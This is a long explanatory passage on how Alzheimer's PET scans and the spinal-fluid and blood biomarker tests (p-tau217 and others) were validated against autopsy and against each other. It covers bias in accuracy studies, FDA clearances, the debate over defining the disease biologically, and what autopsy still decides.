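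The trial's test of success was lenient. It required three of the five readers to have confidence intervals with lower bounds of at least 50% on both measures, and flipping a coin would score 50% on both.

Flortaucipir is less reliable at detecting earlier disease. If stages III and IV also count as positive, the sensitivity of the same readings falls to between 68% and 86%, according to the US label text on DrugCentral. Vrillon (2025), which compared the scan with a blood test in San Francisco, found no raised scan signal at intermediate grades of pathology. Fagan's *Flortaucipir Meets Primary Endpoints in Phase 3 Autopsy Trial* quotes the neurologist Gil Rabinovici as saying that most people consider stages III and IV clinically meaningful and that a tau tracer should ideally work at those stages too.

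As more autopsies became available, van Tol, Groot and colleagues (2026) pooled five sets of results covering 400 people in *A probabilistic framework for clinicopathological Alzheimer's disease using tau-PET*. They used measured tracer uptake instead of visual readings, and found a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 84.2% for stages V and VI. One group supplied 248 of the 400 people. The two smallest sets together included only ten brains with advanced tangles, and the scan detected seven of them.

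### Spectrum bias

The people in these trials differed from the patients who would get the scans, who typically have early or uncertain memory trouble and years to live. Error from testing a method on unrepresentative cases is called *spectrum bias*. It usually makes a test look better than it is, because researchers tend to recruit clear cases and clearly healthy people. Only four of the first 35 florbetapir brains had sparse plaques. The rest had none, moderate or frequent plaques.

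The individual results that Ikonomovic and colleagues published show how much this matters. They are grouped here by the single CERAD score.

| Neuritic plaques at autopsy | Brains | Positive scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0 |
| Sparse | 20 | 9 |
| Moderate | 32 | 27 |
| Frequent | 37 | 36 |

A study that included only the brains with no plaques or frequent plaques would have found a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 100%, compared with 84% and 55% for a study of only the two middle groups. Part of that drop comes from the standard, since the 15 brains on which the two plaque scores disagreed were all in the middle groups. The readers also agreed with each other less, and felt less sure, when the plaque burden was near the threshold.

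The main remedy was to recruit more widely. The flutemetamol trials enrolled people from hospices as well as dementia clinics, because someone dying of cancer at 80 may well have a moderate amount of amyloid and no dementia. As a result, about half of the 106 brains were in the middle groups. The flortaucipir trial had less success. *Early tau detection in flortaucipir images* gives the Braak stages of 60 people from that trial, and 38 were at stage V or VI.

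A second flortaucipir study also showed readers scans from 159 people whom doctors were evaluating for Alzheimer's disease. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between readers was 0.90 for these patients and 0.82 for the terminally ill, according to NeurologyLive. Ordinary patients' scans were evidently no harder to agree on, though all five readers could agree and still be wrong. Farrar, Molinuevo and Zanette (2019), in *Is there a difference in regional read [18F]flutemetamol amyloid patterns*, compared the brain regions that readers marked as positive in 180 people near the end of life and 232 with mild cognitive impairment. This kind of comparison can show whether the two groups' scans look alike, but there is still no autopsy tissue to check the second group's scans against.

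### Verification bias

An autopsy study can only check people who consent and die. If the chance of being checked is related to the scan result or to the disease, the accuracy figures will be wrong, an error called *verification bias*. Suppose a scan with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is given to 100 people with plaques and 100 without. It is positive in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. If everyone with a positive scan has an autopsy but only a quarter of those with negative scans do, the autopsies will include 80 detected cases and 5 missed ones, so sensitivity will appear to be 94%. They will also include 20 false positives and 20 true negatives, so specificity will appear to be 50%.

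If researchers know these proportions, they can correct the figures by counting each autopsied person with a negative scan four times. This works only if those people are typical of everyone with a negative scan.

The end-of-life trials avoided much of the selection bias by getting consent to autopsy at enrolment, before anyone knew the scan result. Few people dropped out after that. In the flortaucipir trial, 67 of the 73 people who died had a valid autopsy. But the volunteers were still not representative. The 64 people in that trial's main analysis had an average age of 82.5, and 62 of them were white.

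In ordinary care, few patients' scans are ever checked against autopsy. Collij, Farrar and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical outcomes up to 9 years after [18F]flutemetamol amyloid-PET*, followed 200 patients at an Amsterdam memory clinic. Nearly half died during follow-up, but autopsy results were available for only four. The scan was right in all four, which is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to estimate accuracy.

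The researchers also compared later diagnoses with the scans. Of 73 patients with a positive scan and enough follow-up, only two had a different diagnosis at the end. The doctors making the later diagnoses already knew the scan results, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cognitive tests were somewhat more independent evidence, and patients with positive scans declined faster on several of them.

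Researchers can also check scans against biopsies from living people. Surgeons treating normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, can take a small piece of cortex during the operation. Flutemetamol scans had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 100% against biopsies, according to MDedge's *Autopsy, Biopsy Data Support Amyloid Imaging Agents*. With biopsies, researchers don't have to wait for patients to die, but a biopsy samples only one spot, and people who need brain surgery are also an unusual group.

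### Changes between scan and death

The brain can also change between the scan and death. If plaques develop in that time, a scan that was correctly negative will look like a miss, and one that was wrongly positive will look correct.

Studies recruited people close to death mainly to keep the time between scan and death short. Clark and colleagues also analysed deaths within a year separately, and two of their three missed cases were among the 13 people with longer intervals. Plaques that kept growing after the scan could explain this, but with so few cases it could easily be chance. In the flutemetamol series, the interval had no significant effect on the results, although one of the missed patients lived for 611 days after the scan.

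Amadoru and colleagues worked from existing records, so they could not keep the interval between scan and death short. The median was 2.75 years. To account for this gap, they adjusted each score using a curve of how amyloid usually builds up, which rises very slowly below 20 Centiloids and by up to 5 a year between 40 and 110. The adjustment raised the cut-off for moderate or frequent plaques only slightly, from 20.1 to 21.3.

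The person whose score set that cut-off died 5.6 years after the scan, and the autopsy found frequent plaques. The curve describes average growth, so it added barely one Centiloid over those years. This person's plaques may have grown unusually fast, or the scan may have missed some that were already there, and the autopsy came too late to tell which.

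## How did spinal-fluid and blood tests come to be judged against other tests?

Researchers checked amyloid scans against brain tissue. They then checked most spinal-fluid tests against scans, and most blood tests against scans or spinal fluid. A blood result therefore usually counts as correct if it agrees with another test, which earlier studies had compared with autopsy.

Spinal-fluid tests came before blood tests. Cerebrospinal fluid surrounds the brain, and a doctor can collect it through a needle in the lower back. When plaques form, the fluid usually contains less amyloid 1-42, a form of the protein that clumps easily, probably because the plaques trap it. People differ in how much amyloid they produce, so laboratories often divide the level of amyloid 1-42 by the level of amyloid 1-40, a more common form that changes less. The level of phosphorylated tau in the fluid, by contrast,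 rises.

Fujirebio's Lumipulse spinal-fluid test, which measures a ratio of this kind, was the first test in its legal category at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The category covers tests that predict whether a patient will be positive for plaques or tangles "as measured by PET imaging agents", according to Innolitics' *Lumipulse G ß-Amyloid Ratio (1-42/1-40)*, which reproduces the FDA's text. Because such a test has to predict the scan result, a study would count it as an error if the fluid correctly indicated plaques that the scan had missed.

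Spinal-fluid tests and scans usually agree. Innolitics reports that a similar ratio test from Roche, another maker, was positive in 88.2% of people with a positive scan and negative in 92.6% of people with a negative scan. These figures alone cannot show which test was wrong when the two disagreed.

Grothe, Moscoso and colleagues reported in *Associations of Fully Automated CSF and Novel Plasma Biomarkers With Alzheimer Disease* (2021) that nobody had yet compared Roche's automated spinal-fluid tests with brain tissue. The recommended cut-offs had come from agreement with scans or from doctors' diagnoses.

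Scans had advantages over autopsies. In Roche's study of a p-tau217 blood test, which the FDA (2026) published in summary, the median gap between blood sample and scan was 30 days, whereas an autopsy may come years later. The study included 958 people with cognitive symptoms, 238 of them from primary care. Autopsy trials that recruit from hospices cannot easily include such people. Using scans therefore reduced spectrum bias, although a scan is a less direct reference standard than an autopsy.

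### The cleared blood tests

The FDA cleared the first of these blood tests in May 2025. By late August 2026 it had cleared four, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *FDA Clears Elecsys pTau217 Blood Test for Alzheimer's* (2026). To get clearance, a company must show that its test is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA's documents give the reference standard that each company used to measure accuracy.

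| Test and maker | Cleared | People | Reference standard | Positive on the reference | Positive results confirmed | Negative results confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumipulse plasma ratio (Fujirebio) | May 2025 | 499 | PET for 152, Lumipulse spinal-fluid ratio for 347 | 51% | 92% | 97% |
| Elecsys pTau181 (Roche) | October 2025 | 312 | PET | 13% | 22% | 98% |
| PrecivityAD2 (C2N) | August 2026 | 1,142 | PET or Lumipulse spinal-fluid ratio | 53% | 98% | 93% |
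| Elecsys pTau217 (Roche) | August 2026 | 958 | PET | 39% | 89% | 95% |

The last two columns are predictive values, which depend on how common amyloid was in each study, so they can't be used to rank the tests. In one study of Roche's p-tau217 test, the scan confirmed 90% of positive results in specialist care, where 45% of people had a positive scan, but 78% in primary care, where 21% did. The percentages also leave out unclear results, which were about a fifth of all results for both the Lumipulse plasma ratio and the p-tau217 test.

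Roche's p-tau181 test is useful mainly for ruling amyloid out. The FDA reports that it was positive in 38 of the 41 people with a positive scan, but also in 132 of the 271 with a negative one. Of the people who tested negative, 98% had a negative scan, but that figure is high partly because 87% of all participants had negative scans.

Fujirebio's blood test reports the ratio of p-tau217 to amyloid 1-42. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that 347 of the study's 499 participants had the company's spinal-fluid test as their reference and the other 152 had a scan, with none having both. For about 70% of participants, the study therefore compared one Fujirebio test with another. Both tests run on the same kind of machine and measure amyloid 1-42, and Fujirebio calibrated the blood measurement of that protein to the spinal-fluid one.

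Fujirebio's spinal-fluid test had three roles in the evidence for PrecivityAD2, C2N's blood test. According to C2N's summary, which the FDA (2026) published, the company trained the blood test's scoring formula on scans from 583 people. It then chose cut-offs so that the blood test would perform about as well against scans as the spinal-fluid test did. Next, it measured accuracy in a separate group, using either a scan or the spinal-fluid test as the reference. Finally, it named the spinal-fluid test as the existing product to which PrecivityAD2 was equivalent.

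Roche claimed that its p-tau217 test was equivalent to Fujirebio's blood test. Fujirebio had claimed that its blood test was equivalent to its own spinal-fluid test, which was meant to predict a scan result, and scans had been accepted after being checked against autopsy. These legal claims connect Roche's test to scans through two Fujirebio tests, but Roche compared its test with scans directly, so errors in Fujirebio's tests did not carry over into most of Roche's accuracy figures.

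Spinal-fluid results did affect the reference standard in Roche's study, though. Six trained readers examined each scan without knowing the blood or spinal-fluid results. They all agreed on 684 of the 958 scans and split evenly on 84. To break a tie, Roche excluded the reader whose verdicts agreed least with the spinal-fluid results and used the majority verdict of the other five.

Only 295 scans had at least four positive votes, but 378 were finally classified as positive, so 83 of the 84 tied scans must have been counted as positive. More than a fifth of the positive scans were therefore classified that way because of a rule based on spinal fluid. If Roche had counted ties as negative, 31% of participants would have had amyloid according to the reference standard, instead of 39%. The tie-break may still have been right, since the excluded reader may have been missing real amyloid.

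### If the reference standard makes mistakes

Errors in a reference standard can make a good test look worse. Let π be the share of people who really have plaques, S sensitivity and C specificity, with a small t for the test and a small r for the reference. Suppose that, among people with plaques, the test is no more likely to miss someone whom the reference also missed, and that the same holds for false positives among people without plaques. The errors are then independent, and:

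apparent sensitivity = [π·Sₜ·Sᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Cₜ)(1 − Cᵣ)] ÷ [π·Sᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Cᵣ)]

The denominator is the number of people who are positive on the reference, rightly or wrongly, and the numerator is the number of those people who are also positive on the test.

For example, suppose that half of 2,000 people have plaques, and a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity is judged against an imperfect reference. The reference has 92% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is close to what the amyloid scan trials found. The reference correctly identifies 920 people with plaques and wrongly flags 50 without them, for 970 positives. The test is positive in 828 of the 920 and 5 of the 50, so its sensitivity appears to be 833 out of 970, or 86%, instead of 90%. Its specificity appears to be 84% instead of 90%. Even a perfect test would appear to have a sensitivity of only 95%, because it would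 be negative in the 50 people whom the reference wrongly flagged.

The distortion is larger when plaques are rare. If only 200 of the 2,000 people have them, the reference finds 184 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 1,800. A third of its positives are false, so the test's apparent sensitivity falls to 64%.

Someone who knows how accurate the reference test is can reverse this reasoning to estimate the new test's true accuracy. Roche's p-tau217 test was above its upper cut-off in 75% of people with a positive scan and 6% of people with a negative one. If the scans had 92% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the two tests' errors were independent, the blood test's true sensitivity at that cut-off would be about 81% and its specificity about 98%. These estimates are higher than the uncorrected 75% and 94%, but they depend on the errors being independent, which can't be checked from Roche's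 comparison.

### If both tests make the same mistakes

Shared errors have the opposite effect. In a variation on the first example, there are still 1,000 people with plaques and 1,000 without, and both tests are as accurate as before. But the test's 100 missed cases now include all 80 that the reference missed, and its 100 false positives include all 50 of the reference's.

| | True value | Apparent value, independent errors | Apparent value, shared errors |
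|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 86% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 84% | 95% |

The test now detects 900 of the 920 true cases that the reference found, and it is also positive for all 50 of the reference's false positives, so it matches 950 of the reference's 970 positive results. A study would report a sensitivity of 98%, even though the test misses one true case in ten. Recruiting more people would make this figure more precise but not more accurate.

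Errors could overlap like this for several reasons. Early disease is probably the most important, since a brain with few plaques may give a weak signal on a scan and also cause little change in the blood. Two tests that measure the same protein can also share errors. For example, someone who had little amyloid 1-42 for a reason unrelated to plaques could test positive on both of Fujirebio's ratios. And if a company trains a test's formula on scans, the formula may reproduce any of the scans' mistakes that follow a pattern.

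Scans and blood tests are unlikely to share some errors. For example, severe brain shrinkage can make plaques hard to see on a scan, but there is no obvious reason it would hide p-tau217 in the blood.

The FDA reports Fujirebio's results separately for each reference, which allows a rough check for shared errors. If Fujirebio's blood and spinal-fluid tests shared many errors, the blood test should have agreed better with spinal fluid than with scans. It was positive in 77% of people with positive spinal fluid and 85% of those with a positive scan. With either reference, about 7% to 8% of people with a negative reference result had a positive blood test. This is mildly reassuring, but the two groups were different. Doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in two-thirds of the people with a spinal-fluid reference and only 39% of those with a scan.

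Statisticians can also estimate accuracy without a reference standard, but those methods too need assumptions about which errors the tests share. Comparing the tests with brain tissue is a more direct check.

### Later comparisons with brain tissue

Grothe and colleagues compared Roche's spinal-fluid tests with autopsy results in 45 people who had given samples an average of 2.9 years before death. Doctors had diagnosed 35 of them with Alzheimer's dementia, but eight of the 35 had too little Alzheimer's pathology at autopsy to confirm the diagnosis. Measures that included tau separated the 27 confirmed cases from those eight with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.97. This was a demanding test because all 35 had received the same diagnosis in life, but eight people is a very small comparison group.

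The researchers also compared the confirmed cases with 146 healthy people, and one ratio separated the groups perfectly. But the healthy people had no autopsies. The researchers selected them because their amyloid scans were negative, so even this study of brain tissue relied partly on a proxy.

The evidence for blood was weaker. Among the 26 people who also had blood samples, p-tau181 separated confirmed cases from the healthy group with an AUC of 0.91. But when Grothe and colleagues tested whether it could detect intermediate or advanced tangles among the people who had autopsies, the AUC was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.98). That interval includes 0.5, the AUC of a test no better than guessing.

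P-tau217 has done better. *Association of [18F]Flortaucipir-PET and Plasma p-Tau217 With Tau Neuropathology* (2026), a study at the University of California San Francisco, compared it with the flortaucipir tau scan in 73 patients from a specialist dementia centre. All of them had a scan and an autopsy, a median of 3.9 years apart, and 56 also had a blood sample. The main disease at autopsy was Alzheimer's in 39 of the 73 and frontotemporal degeneration in 30.

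| What the test had to detect | AUC of tau scan | AUC of p-tau217 in blood |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tangles (Braak stage V or VI) | 0.91–0.92 | 0.90 |
| Intermediate or high Alzheimer's neuropathologic change | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The blood test was about as good as the scan at detecting advanced tangles. The scan seems better in the second row, but the study is too small to be sure. The study reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.90 for the blood test's AUC of 0.89, which is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty of sampling 56 people. The interval probably describes variation between repeated analyses of the same data. An Arizona study of 105 people found the same AUC for a combination of two blood measures, with an interval of 0.82 to 0.96.

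The scan's AUC of 0.94 for "intermediate or high" must come mostly from people with high pathology, since its signal did not rise at intermediate grades. Both tests also had limited sensitivity for early Alzheimer's tangles in patients whose main disease was something else. Comparing the two tests with each other would miss this kind of shared error. Blood and scan results correlated strongly in this study, at 0.75 or more, and a researcher without the autopsies could have taken that as evidence that both were accurate in such patients.

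The Arizona study has a similar gap in the middle of the range. *Specific associations between plasma biomarkers and postmortem amyloid plaque and tau tangle* (Salvadó, Ossenkoppele and colleagues, 2023) compared six blood markers with autopsy results in 105 participants. Of these, 27 had no neuritic plaques, 19 had sparse plaques and 59 had frequent plaques. Nobody had moderate plaques, so the study could not test the markers at that level. Among the 46 people with little or no Alzheimer's pathology, p-tau217 did not correlate significantly with either plaques or tangles.

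The study did help establish what p-tau217 measures. All four cleared tests are meant to detect amyloid, but three of them use p-tau217, a form of tau. Amyloid plaques and tau tangles tend to occur together, so a marker of one will usually correlate with the other. Salvadó and colleagues separated their effects statistically by comparing people with similar amounts of one and different amounts of the other. The correlation of p-tau217 with plaques fell from 0.73 to 0.40, and its correlation with tangles fell from 0.66 to 0.52. Because both correlations remained, p-tau217 appears to reflect both plaques and tangles. A comparison with amyloid scans alone could not have shown this, and a doctor cannot tell from a high result how much of each a patient has.

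Results from one p-tau217 test also may not apply to another. In *Comparison of plasma ALZpath p-Tau217 with Lilly p-Tau217 and p-Tau181*, Bali, Salvadó and colleagues (2025) used two versions on blood from the same 72 people in the Arizona programme. Across three definitions of Alzheimer's pathology at autopsy, ALZpath's version had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.79, and Lilly's had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.89. The San Francisco team used a third version, from Janssen. None of the three is among the tests the FDA had cleared by August 2026, so these autopsies support p-tau217 as a marker more firmly than they support any cleared test.

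## Have biomarkers replaced autopsy?

Biomarkers have largely removed the need to wait for an autopsy to find out whether a patient has plaques. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a biological process, and those for Alzheimer's disease include amyloid scans, spinal-fluid ratios and p-tau217 blood tests. According to Frisoni and colleagues, a scan or a spinal-fluid test must now confirm the disease before a patient can receive a drug that removes amyloid.

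Specialists disagree about what a positive scan means in someone who has no symptoms. Some say the person has Alzheimer's disease, and others say the person only has a higher risk of it. Both sides accept that the scans detect plaques, so a more accurate scan would not end the disagreement.

### Two definitions of the disease

Jack, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *NIA-AA Research Framework*, defined Alzheimer's disease by its plaques and tangles, whether or not the person had symptoms. They argued that symptoms were a poor guide, since some people diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia lack the pathology at autopsy and 30% to 40% of older people with normal cognition have it. A living person counted as having the disease only if markers of both amyloid and tau were abnormal, because pathologists required both plaques and tangles. Abnormal amyloid alone counted as "Alzheimer's pathologic change".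 Jack and colleagues intended the framework only for research and called its use in ordinary medical practice premature.

A later Alzheimer's Association workgroup wrote criteria meant to inform patient care as well. Under *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), one abnormal result is enough for a diagnosis if it comes from an amyloid scan, one of three spinal-fluid ratios or an accurate enough blood test. The workgroup considers people with a positive result and no symptoms to be at risk of symptoms but "not at risk for a disease they already have".

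To be accurate enough, a test must be right at least 90% of the time about whether a person has moderate or frequent plaques. Its results can be checked against autopsy or an approved substitute (a scan or spinal fluid), and the participants must resemble the people who will take the test. This standard is loose where plaques are rare. If only one person in ten had them, a test that always came back negative would be 90% accurate.

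The workgroup used autopsy records to justify dropping the separate tau requirement. Among 4,889 people with moderate or frequent plaques, enough to turn most amyloid scans positive, it counted how many also had tangles at Braak stage III or higher. They were present in 95% of the 4,637 people with symptoms but only 74% of the 252 without. In a second collection of 123 people without symptoms, the figure was 87%. A positive amyloid test is therefore a good proxy for tangles in people with symptoms, but a weaker one in people without symptoms, whose diagnosis is in dispute.

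Jack and colleagues expect most of the remainder to develop tangles if they live long enough. Their evidence comes from 34 people who had a positive scan while well, later became impaired, and had an autopsy. Of these, 32 had at least an intermediate grade of Alzheimer's change. But this group excludes everyone who stayed well, and the prediction is about those people.

The International Working Group, another panel of dementia specialists, takes the opposing view. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) require both a recognised pattern of symptoms and positive biomarkers for a diagnosis. They treat amyloid in a healthy person as a risk factor, much as cardiologists treat high cholesterol. They make an exception for people who are almost certain to develop symptoms, such as carriers of certain rare mutations, and call their condition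 "presymptomatic" Alzheimer's disease.

| Person | 2018 framework | 2024 Association criteria | Working Group, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms, amyloid on a scan, normal tau markers | Alzheimer's pathologic change | Alzheimer's disease | At risk |
| No symptoms, amyloid and widespread cortical tangles on scans | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease | Presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease |
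| Typical symptoms, amyloid and tangles on scans | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease |

When Jack presented a draft of the 2024 criteria, critics objected in a comment on Alzforum that there was no infallible reference to test the definition against. They were right that an autopsy cannot settle a definition. A pathologist can confirm that someone who died with normal cognition had plaques and tangles, but Jack and the critics would still disagree about whether that person had Alzheimer's disease. The critics also wrote that none of the biomarkers had been properly validated, which is hard to reconcile with the autopsy trials of amyloid scans.

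### Would the symptoms have come eventually?

The dispute is partly about predicting whether people with amyloid but no symptoms will develop dementia. Most stay well for years. The Working Group collected the evidence in a 2021 paper, *Clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*. In one study, 73 of 88 people with amyloid (83%) showed no changes over five years. In another, 111 of 137 (81%) still had normal cognition after six. Dubois and colleagues also include an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, 1.7 times the risk of about 13% for a similar man without amyloid.

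Jack and colleagues reply that many people with Alzheimer's die of something else before it causes symptoms. They compare the disease to a slow-growing cancer, which exists before the patient feels ill. Their best evidence comes from people with Down syndrome, who overproduce amyloid. Nearly all of them have enough plaques and tangles for a diagnosis by their mid-40s. Symptoms begin on average in the mid-50s, when deaths from other causes are much less common than in old age. In one study, their estimated lifetime risk of dementia was 95%.

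Neither body of evidence is decisive. Five or six years is a short follow-up if amyloid appears 15 to 20 years before dementia, as the 2018 framework suggests. People with Down syndrome have excess amyloid all their lives, so their near-certain course may not apply to someone who starts to build up plaques at 70. Dubois and colleagues accept the cancer comparison for Down syndrome and the rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's, but reject it for the common form.

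In July 2026, Rachel Buckley and colleagues published a newer study in *JAMA* that pooled six cohorts and trials. All 2,684 older adults in it had normal cognition when they gave blood, and about 478 later became impaired. People with very high p-tau217, meaning more than twice the study average, had a 38% risk of impairment over five years and 78% over ten, according to *Blood-Based Test Can Predict Risk of Developing Symptoms of Alzheimer's*, an account from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the work. For people slightly above the average, the risks were about 15% and 45%, according to Patient Care Online's *Plasma p-Tau217 Estimates Long-Term Cognitive Impairment Risk in Asymptomatic Adults* (2026).

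Supporters of the biological definition can point out that risk rose steadily with p-tau217, as expected if the marker tracks the progress of a single disease. The link was also strongest in people whose scans showed amyloid. But by the same estimates, 62% of the group with the highest levels would still be unimpaired after five years, which fits the Working Group's label of "at risk".

The ten-year figures are much less certain than the five-year ones, because the average follow-up was just under five years. The study also measured cognitive impairment in general, without autopsies to confirm the cause. In a commentary described in ABC News' *Study shows blood test can help identify people at high risk* (2026), Suzanne Schindler and David Wolk noted that some participants may have had vascular dementia, and that older people may die of something else first. They concluded that the tests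 were "not yet precise enough to guide individualized prognosis".

A marker can be clearly linked to later illness in a group and still predict poorly for one person. In *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 and Incident Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Shadyab (2026) found that p-tau217 in older women with normal cognition was associated with impairment up to 25 years later. But p-tau217 and age together had an AUC of only 0.72 in White women and 0.70 in Black women. Among Black women, p-tau217 alone was not associated with later mild cognitive impairment.

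The two groups come closest to agreeing about people whose scans show tangles as well as amyloid. Jack and colleagues cite a large analysis of people with normal cognition. Compared with those whose amyloid and tau scans were both normal, people with amyloid alone progressed to dementia at 1.5 times the rate, and people with amyloid and tangles across the cortex at about 40 times the rate. The Working Group already describes this last group as having presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease, and it expects to add other biomarker profiles as evidence accumulates. Very high p-tau217 might become one of them, but researchers would first need a cut-off that works in more than one study.

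Both groups also advise against testing people without symptoms, except in research. They therefore disagree less in practice than their definitions suggest, at least while doctors control the tests. Dubois and colleagues doubt that doctors will keep that control, because companies have begun selling blood tests directly to the public. They expect many healthy people to be diagnosed with a disease that may never affect them, and some to seek drugs for it.

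### Is Alzheimer's the main disease?

In patients who already have dementia, the harder problem is finding out whether Alzheimer's is causing it. *Postmortem Associations Between Alzheimer Disease Pathology and Plasma pTau217, GFAP, and NfL* (Kivisäkk, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) covers 187 people in Massachusetts who gave blood within six years of death and then had an autopsy. Alzheimer's was the main disease in 85 of them, and the other 102 had a different main disease.

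P-tau217 was raised in 23% of those 102 people, or about two dozen. Of these, 62% had an intermediate or high grade of Alzheimer's change alongside their main disease, so a doctor who called all the raised results false positives would be wrong about most of them. The rest had levels only just above the cut-off.

The number of errors depends on what the test is supposed to detect. If the target is Alzheimer's as the main disease, all two dozen results were wrong, and the test's specificity was 77%. If the target is substantial Alzheimer's pathology, only about nine were wrong. Kivisäkk and colleagues prefer the second reading, and argue that a positive result in someone with another suspected dementia should count as evidence of co-pathology.

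P-tau217 levels were also similar in people with and without Lewy bodies or several other common pathologies, so those diseases do not seem to raise the marker by themselves. GFAP, a blood marker of reactions in the brain's support cells, was much less specific and was raised in 48% of people who had no Alzheimer's change. The team set its p-tau217 cut-off using people from the same study, which is one reason for caution. A negative p-tau217 result is not conclusive either, because the marker had limited sensitivity for early tangles in such patients in the San Francisco autopsy study.

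These results support the claim that a blood test can detect Alzheimer's pathology, and the biological definition depends on that claim. They also support the Working Group's warning about using the test result to name a patient's illness. The group's 2021 paper gives the example of a patient with hallucinations, the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease, and positive Alzheimer's markers. The diagnosis is Alzheimer's disease under the 2018 framework, but dementia with Lewy bodies under the usual criteria for that condition. In 2024, Jack and colleagues partly met this objection by leaving the doctor to judge how much Alzheimer's contributes to the illness and suggesting a tau scan to help.

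### Does removing plaques help patients?

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as being able to manage their own money. Drug trials often use surrogates because the real outcome takes longer to appear. Autopsies showed that amyloid scans detect plaques, but they could not show whether a drug that clears the plaques seen on a scan would also preserve memory. To test that, researchers had to give some patients the drug and others a placebo, and compare how quickly the two groups declined.

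Aducanumab and lecanemab are antibodies that remove amyloid. In June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval, which can be based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The surrogate here was the fall in amyloid on scans. Aducanumab's maker had already run two large trials of nearly identical design and stopped both early because success looked unlikely. Later analysis showed that amyloid had fallen in both trials, but the high dose had slowed decline in only one.

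In January 2023, the FDA also gave lecanemab accelerated approval because it lowered amyloid. Six months later, the FDA converted this to full approval, based on a trial that measured symptoms in about 1,800 people. Over 18 months, people on placebo worsened by an average of 1.66 points on an 18-point scale of dementia severity, and people on lecanemab by 1.21. That is a 27% slower decline, though doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the 0.45-point difference. The scans detected plaques equally well in both drugs' trials, but lecanemab had the stronger case because its main trial showed an effect on patients.

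Gantenerumab, a third antibody, shows the risk of relying on the scan. Dubois and colleagues report that a high dose cleared about as much amyloid as aducanumab did, without helping patients. Jack and colleagues find that across all the trials, successful and failed, larger reductions in amyloid went with larger benefits. On that view, gantenerumab may have removed too little. The pattern is encouraging, but the trials didn't randomly assign patients to different amounts of clearance, and they differed in other ways too.

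The 2018 framework had called for trials in which a treatment changed both the biomarkers and the symptoms, and said that such results would establish "criterion validity". Jack and colleagues now cite the successful trials as solid support for a biological definition. The trials are good evidence that amyloid contributes to decline in people with early symptoms, but they did not enrol healthy people with amyloid, so they do not show what would happen to that group.

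Prevention trials enrol healthy people, whose symptoms may take many years to appear, so researchers are especially tempted to use a surrogate. Dubois and colleagues fear that the biological definition would let a company seek approval for a preventive drug without showing any effect on symptoms. If amyloid defines the disease, a drug that removes it might seem to treat the disease by definition. Jack and colleagues, however, hold that a treated patient whose scan turns negative still has Alzheimer's disease. Among people who stopped treatment, a little amyloid returned and symptoms progressed about as fast as in people on placebo.

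Treatment therefore changes what a negative scan means, and it can change what other markers mean too. In untreated patients, a shrinking brain usually indicates that nerve cells are dying. But patients on amyloid-clearing antibodies often lose more brain volume than those on placebo, even in trials where their thinking declined more slowly. Fluid shifts, or the removal of plaques and the inflammation around them, might explain this. A researcher who used brain volume as the surrogate could have concluded that an effective drug was harmful.

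P-tau217 has a similar limitation when doctors want to know how advanced the disease is. Di Molfetta, Brum and colleagues (2026), in *Plasma Biomarkers for Neocortical Tau Burden*, describe it as established for detecting amyloid but "suboptimal" for identifying advanced tangles in the cortex. The marker had good results for advanced tangles in the San Francisco study, but the comparison there was easier because many patients had a different main disease and few Alzheimer's tangles. It is harder to separate early from advanced tangles among people who all have amyloid.

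### What autopsy still decides

Autopsy remains the only way to confirm some of the diseases that accompany Alzheimer's. One of the most common is LATE, in which the protein TDP-43 builds up in the brain and damages memory in old age. There is no confirmed test for it in living people. Jack and colleagues describe an 89-year-old man who had been diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's several years earlier. His amyloid scan was positive, but his tau scan showed too little tau to explain his dementia, and his hippocampus had shrunk severely. They reasonably inferred that he probably had LATE as well as Alzheimer's, but confirming this would take a sample of his brain.

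His case was not unusual. According to the Working Group's 2021 paper, autopsy series of people with Alzheimer's-type dementia found Alzheimer's pathology alone in only 3% to 30% of cases, depending on age. Researchers also know from these series what the biomarkers miss, since tests for only amyloid and tau cannot show how often another disease is present.

New tests need brain tissue most when they measure something that no accepted test measures. A company can compare a new blood test for amyloid with a scan, but it could compare the first test for LATE only with brain tissue. The same is true of a scan for alpha-synuclein, the protein in Lewy bodies, for which no tracer was available in 2024. An established test can also need checking again when its use changes. A spinal-fluid test detects alpha-synuclein well in Lewy body disease, but less well in multiple system atrophy, where the protein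 has a different shape and collects in different cells.

Jack and colleagues suggest using tau scans as the reference standard for newer blood and spinal-fluid markers of tangles. They also warn that disease stage on a scan is not equivalent to Braak stage, and that every kind of biomarker is less sensitive than a microscope to early pathology. A comparison with scans alone could therefore count correct results as errors.

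Autopsy can also settle which result was right when biomarkers conflict, although too late to help the patient. If a tau scan is positive and an amyloid scan is negative, one result may be just on the wrong side of its cut-off, or the person may have tangles without plaques, which pathologists do not count as Alzheimer's disease. Kidney disease, head injury and cardiac arrest can also distort blood results. Some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, had raised p-tau181, a marker used to detect Alzheimer's, but autopsy found little or no Alzheimer's pathology in their brains.

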